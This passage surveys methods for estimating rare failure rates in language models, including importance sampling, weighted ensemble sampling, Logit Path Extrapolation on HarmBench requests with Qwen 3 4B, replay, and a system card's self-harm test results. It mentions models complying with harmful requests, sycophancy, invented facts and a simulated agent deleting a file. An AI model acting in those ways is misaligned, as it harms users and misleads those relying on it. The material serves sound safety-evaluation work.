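Wu and Hilton first set out the general problem for language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), according to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. They drew inputs from precisely defined distributions and estimated the chance that the model's most probable next token would be a particular one. Importance sampling over the inputs worked best. The task was narrow, since a real failure usually depends on a whole answer.

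Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to whole answers. They compared its estimates with direct estimates from 10,000 answers per query and found that it reached similar accuracy with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 direct samples would contain no failure that rare 95% of the time.

The method also worked for sycophancy and invented facts, on small sets of harmless but leading questions. It helped more with sycophancy, which was the rarer of the two. Such a method is most useful for rare failures, since direct sampling finds common ones with few samples.

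The lowest estimates are hard to verify. If a query has a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the 10,000 direct answers contain one failure on average, so the failure rate measured from them could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. Angell and colleagues excluded queries whose direct answers contained no failure, which removed many of the rarest cases from the comparison. Their tests also covered only single questions and models that do not reason at length before answering. The method requires access to a model's internal parameters, so outsiders generally cannot use it on a commercial model.

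*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the version under test, without a second model. The method pauses while the answers are still incomplete and shifts effort to the partial answers that seem most likely to end in a failure. In methods of this kind, if the developer continues a partial answer in four ways, each continuation gets a quarter of the partial answer's weight, which keeps the total correct. The saving depends on being able to recognise a likely failure while the answer is still incomplete.

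### Logit Path Extrapolation

*Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (Pernice and Aranguri, 2026) also uses a less safe variant of the model. A language model gives each possible next piece of text a score, or *logit*, and turns these scores into probabilities. The paper's method, Logit Path Extrapolation, blends the two models' scores in a proportion set by a number α, from 0 for the less safe variant to 1 for the original model.

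The method samples answers at several values of α where harmful answers are still common. Harmful answers become rarer as α rises, and in the tests, the logarithm of their rate fell in a roughly straight line once the rate was below 50%. Extending this line to α = 1 gives an estimate of the original model's rate. For example, if the rate is 10% at α = 0.4 and 1% at α = 0.6, it falls tenfold with each step of 0.2, so the estimate at α = 1 is 1 in 10,000.

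Small errors in the measured rates become larger errors in the prediction. With 100 answers at each point, one more harmful answer at α = 0.6 would raise the measured rate from 1% to 2% and the predicted rate eightfold, to about 1 in 1,250. Using more points makes the line less sensitive to such errors, but cannot show that it stays straight where nobody has measured it.

Pernice and Aranguri tested their method on Qwen 3 4B, a model with about four billion parameters, using harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set. They kept the requests that the model never complied with in 100 attempts. They then compared how well their method, direct sampling and importance sampling could separate the requests that the model complied with at least once in 100,000 attempts from those it always refused. Their method did as well as direct sampling while using up to 30 times fewer answers, and it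 did better than importance sampling.

The 30-fold saving therefore refers to ranking requests by risk. A method could rank them perfectly and still make every estimated rate ten times too low. The comparison with importance sampling is also limited, because Pernice and Aranguri drew answers directly from the less safe variant, whereas Angell and colleagues first searched for the variant that gave the most precise estimates. Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that the straight line is only an observation and may not hold for other models or behaviours. Their method has the advantage of applying to any test with a pass or fail result, including a test of a whole conversation.

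### What each method assumes

| Method | What it saves | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Harm to users | Past requests and the simulated environment resemble actual use |
| Importance sampling | Answers per prompt, by 10 to 20 times | The second model often gives every important kind of failing answer |
| Weighted Ensemble | Answers per prompt | Partial answers show signs of a coming failure |
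| Logit Path Extrapolation | Answers per prompt, by up to 30 times | The straight line continues to the original model |

The last three methods help with scattered failures but do little for concentrated ones, which take many varied prompts to find. Replay can supply those prompts. The savings come from tests on harmful or leading questions and may not be as large on ordinary conversations.

Some failures can appear only in live use. Deployment Simulation currently generates only one response, so it cannot show how a user reacts to the candidate over the following days. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns and found no meaningful improvement, but a simulated user may not react as a real one would. Past conversations also contain no requests for features that did not exist at the time. If a replayed agent deletes a file in a simulated system, no owner complains, so the developer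 learns of the mistake only if the grader flags it.

Live tests can also contradict tests done beforehand. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the model's August update, describes simulated conversations in which another model plays a difficult user. In the self-harm tests, 90.1% of responses from the updated GPT-5.6 Sol followed OpenAI's rules, compared with 96.7% for the model it replaced. OpenAI calls the drop statistically significant but saw no increase in bad responses about self-harm in its online experiments.

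Both results could be correct, because the simulated users are far more difficult than most real ones. The online test could also have had too few exposures to detect a difference. If the replaced model produced self-harm content as rarely as GPT-5.4, an online test would need about 500,000 responses per version to have an 80% chance of detecting that the rate had doubled. OpenAI says it will keep monitoring the update and investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.
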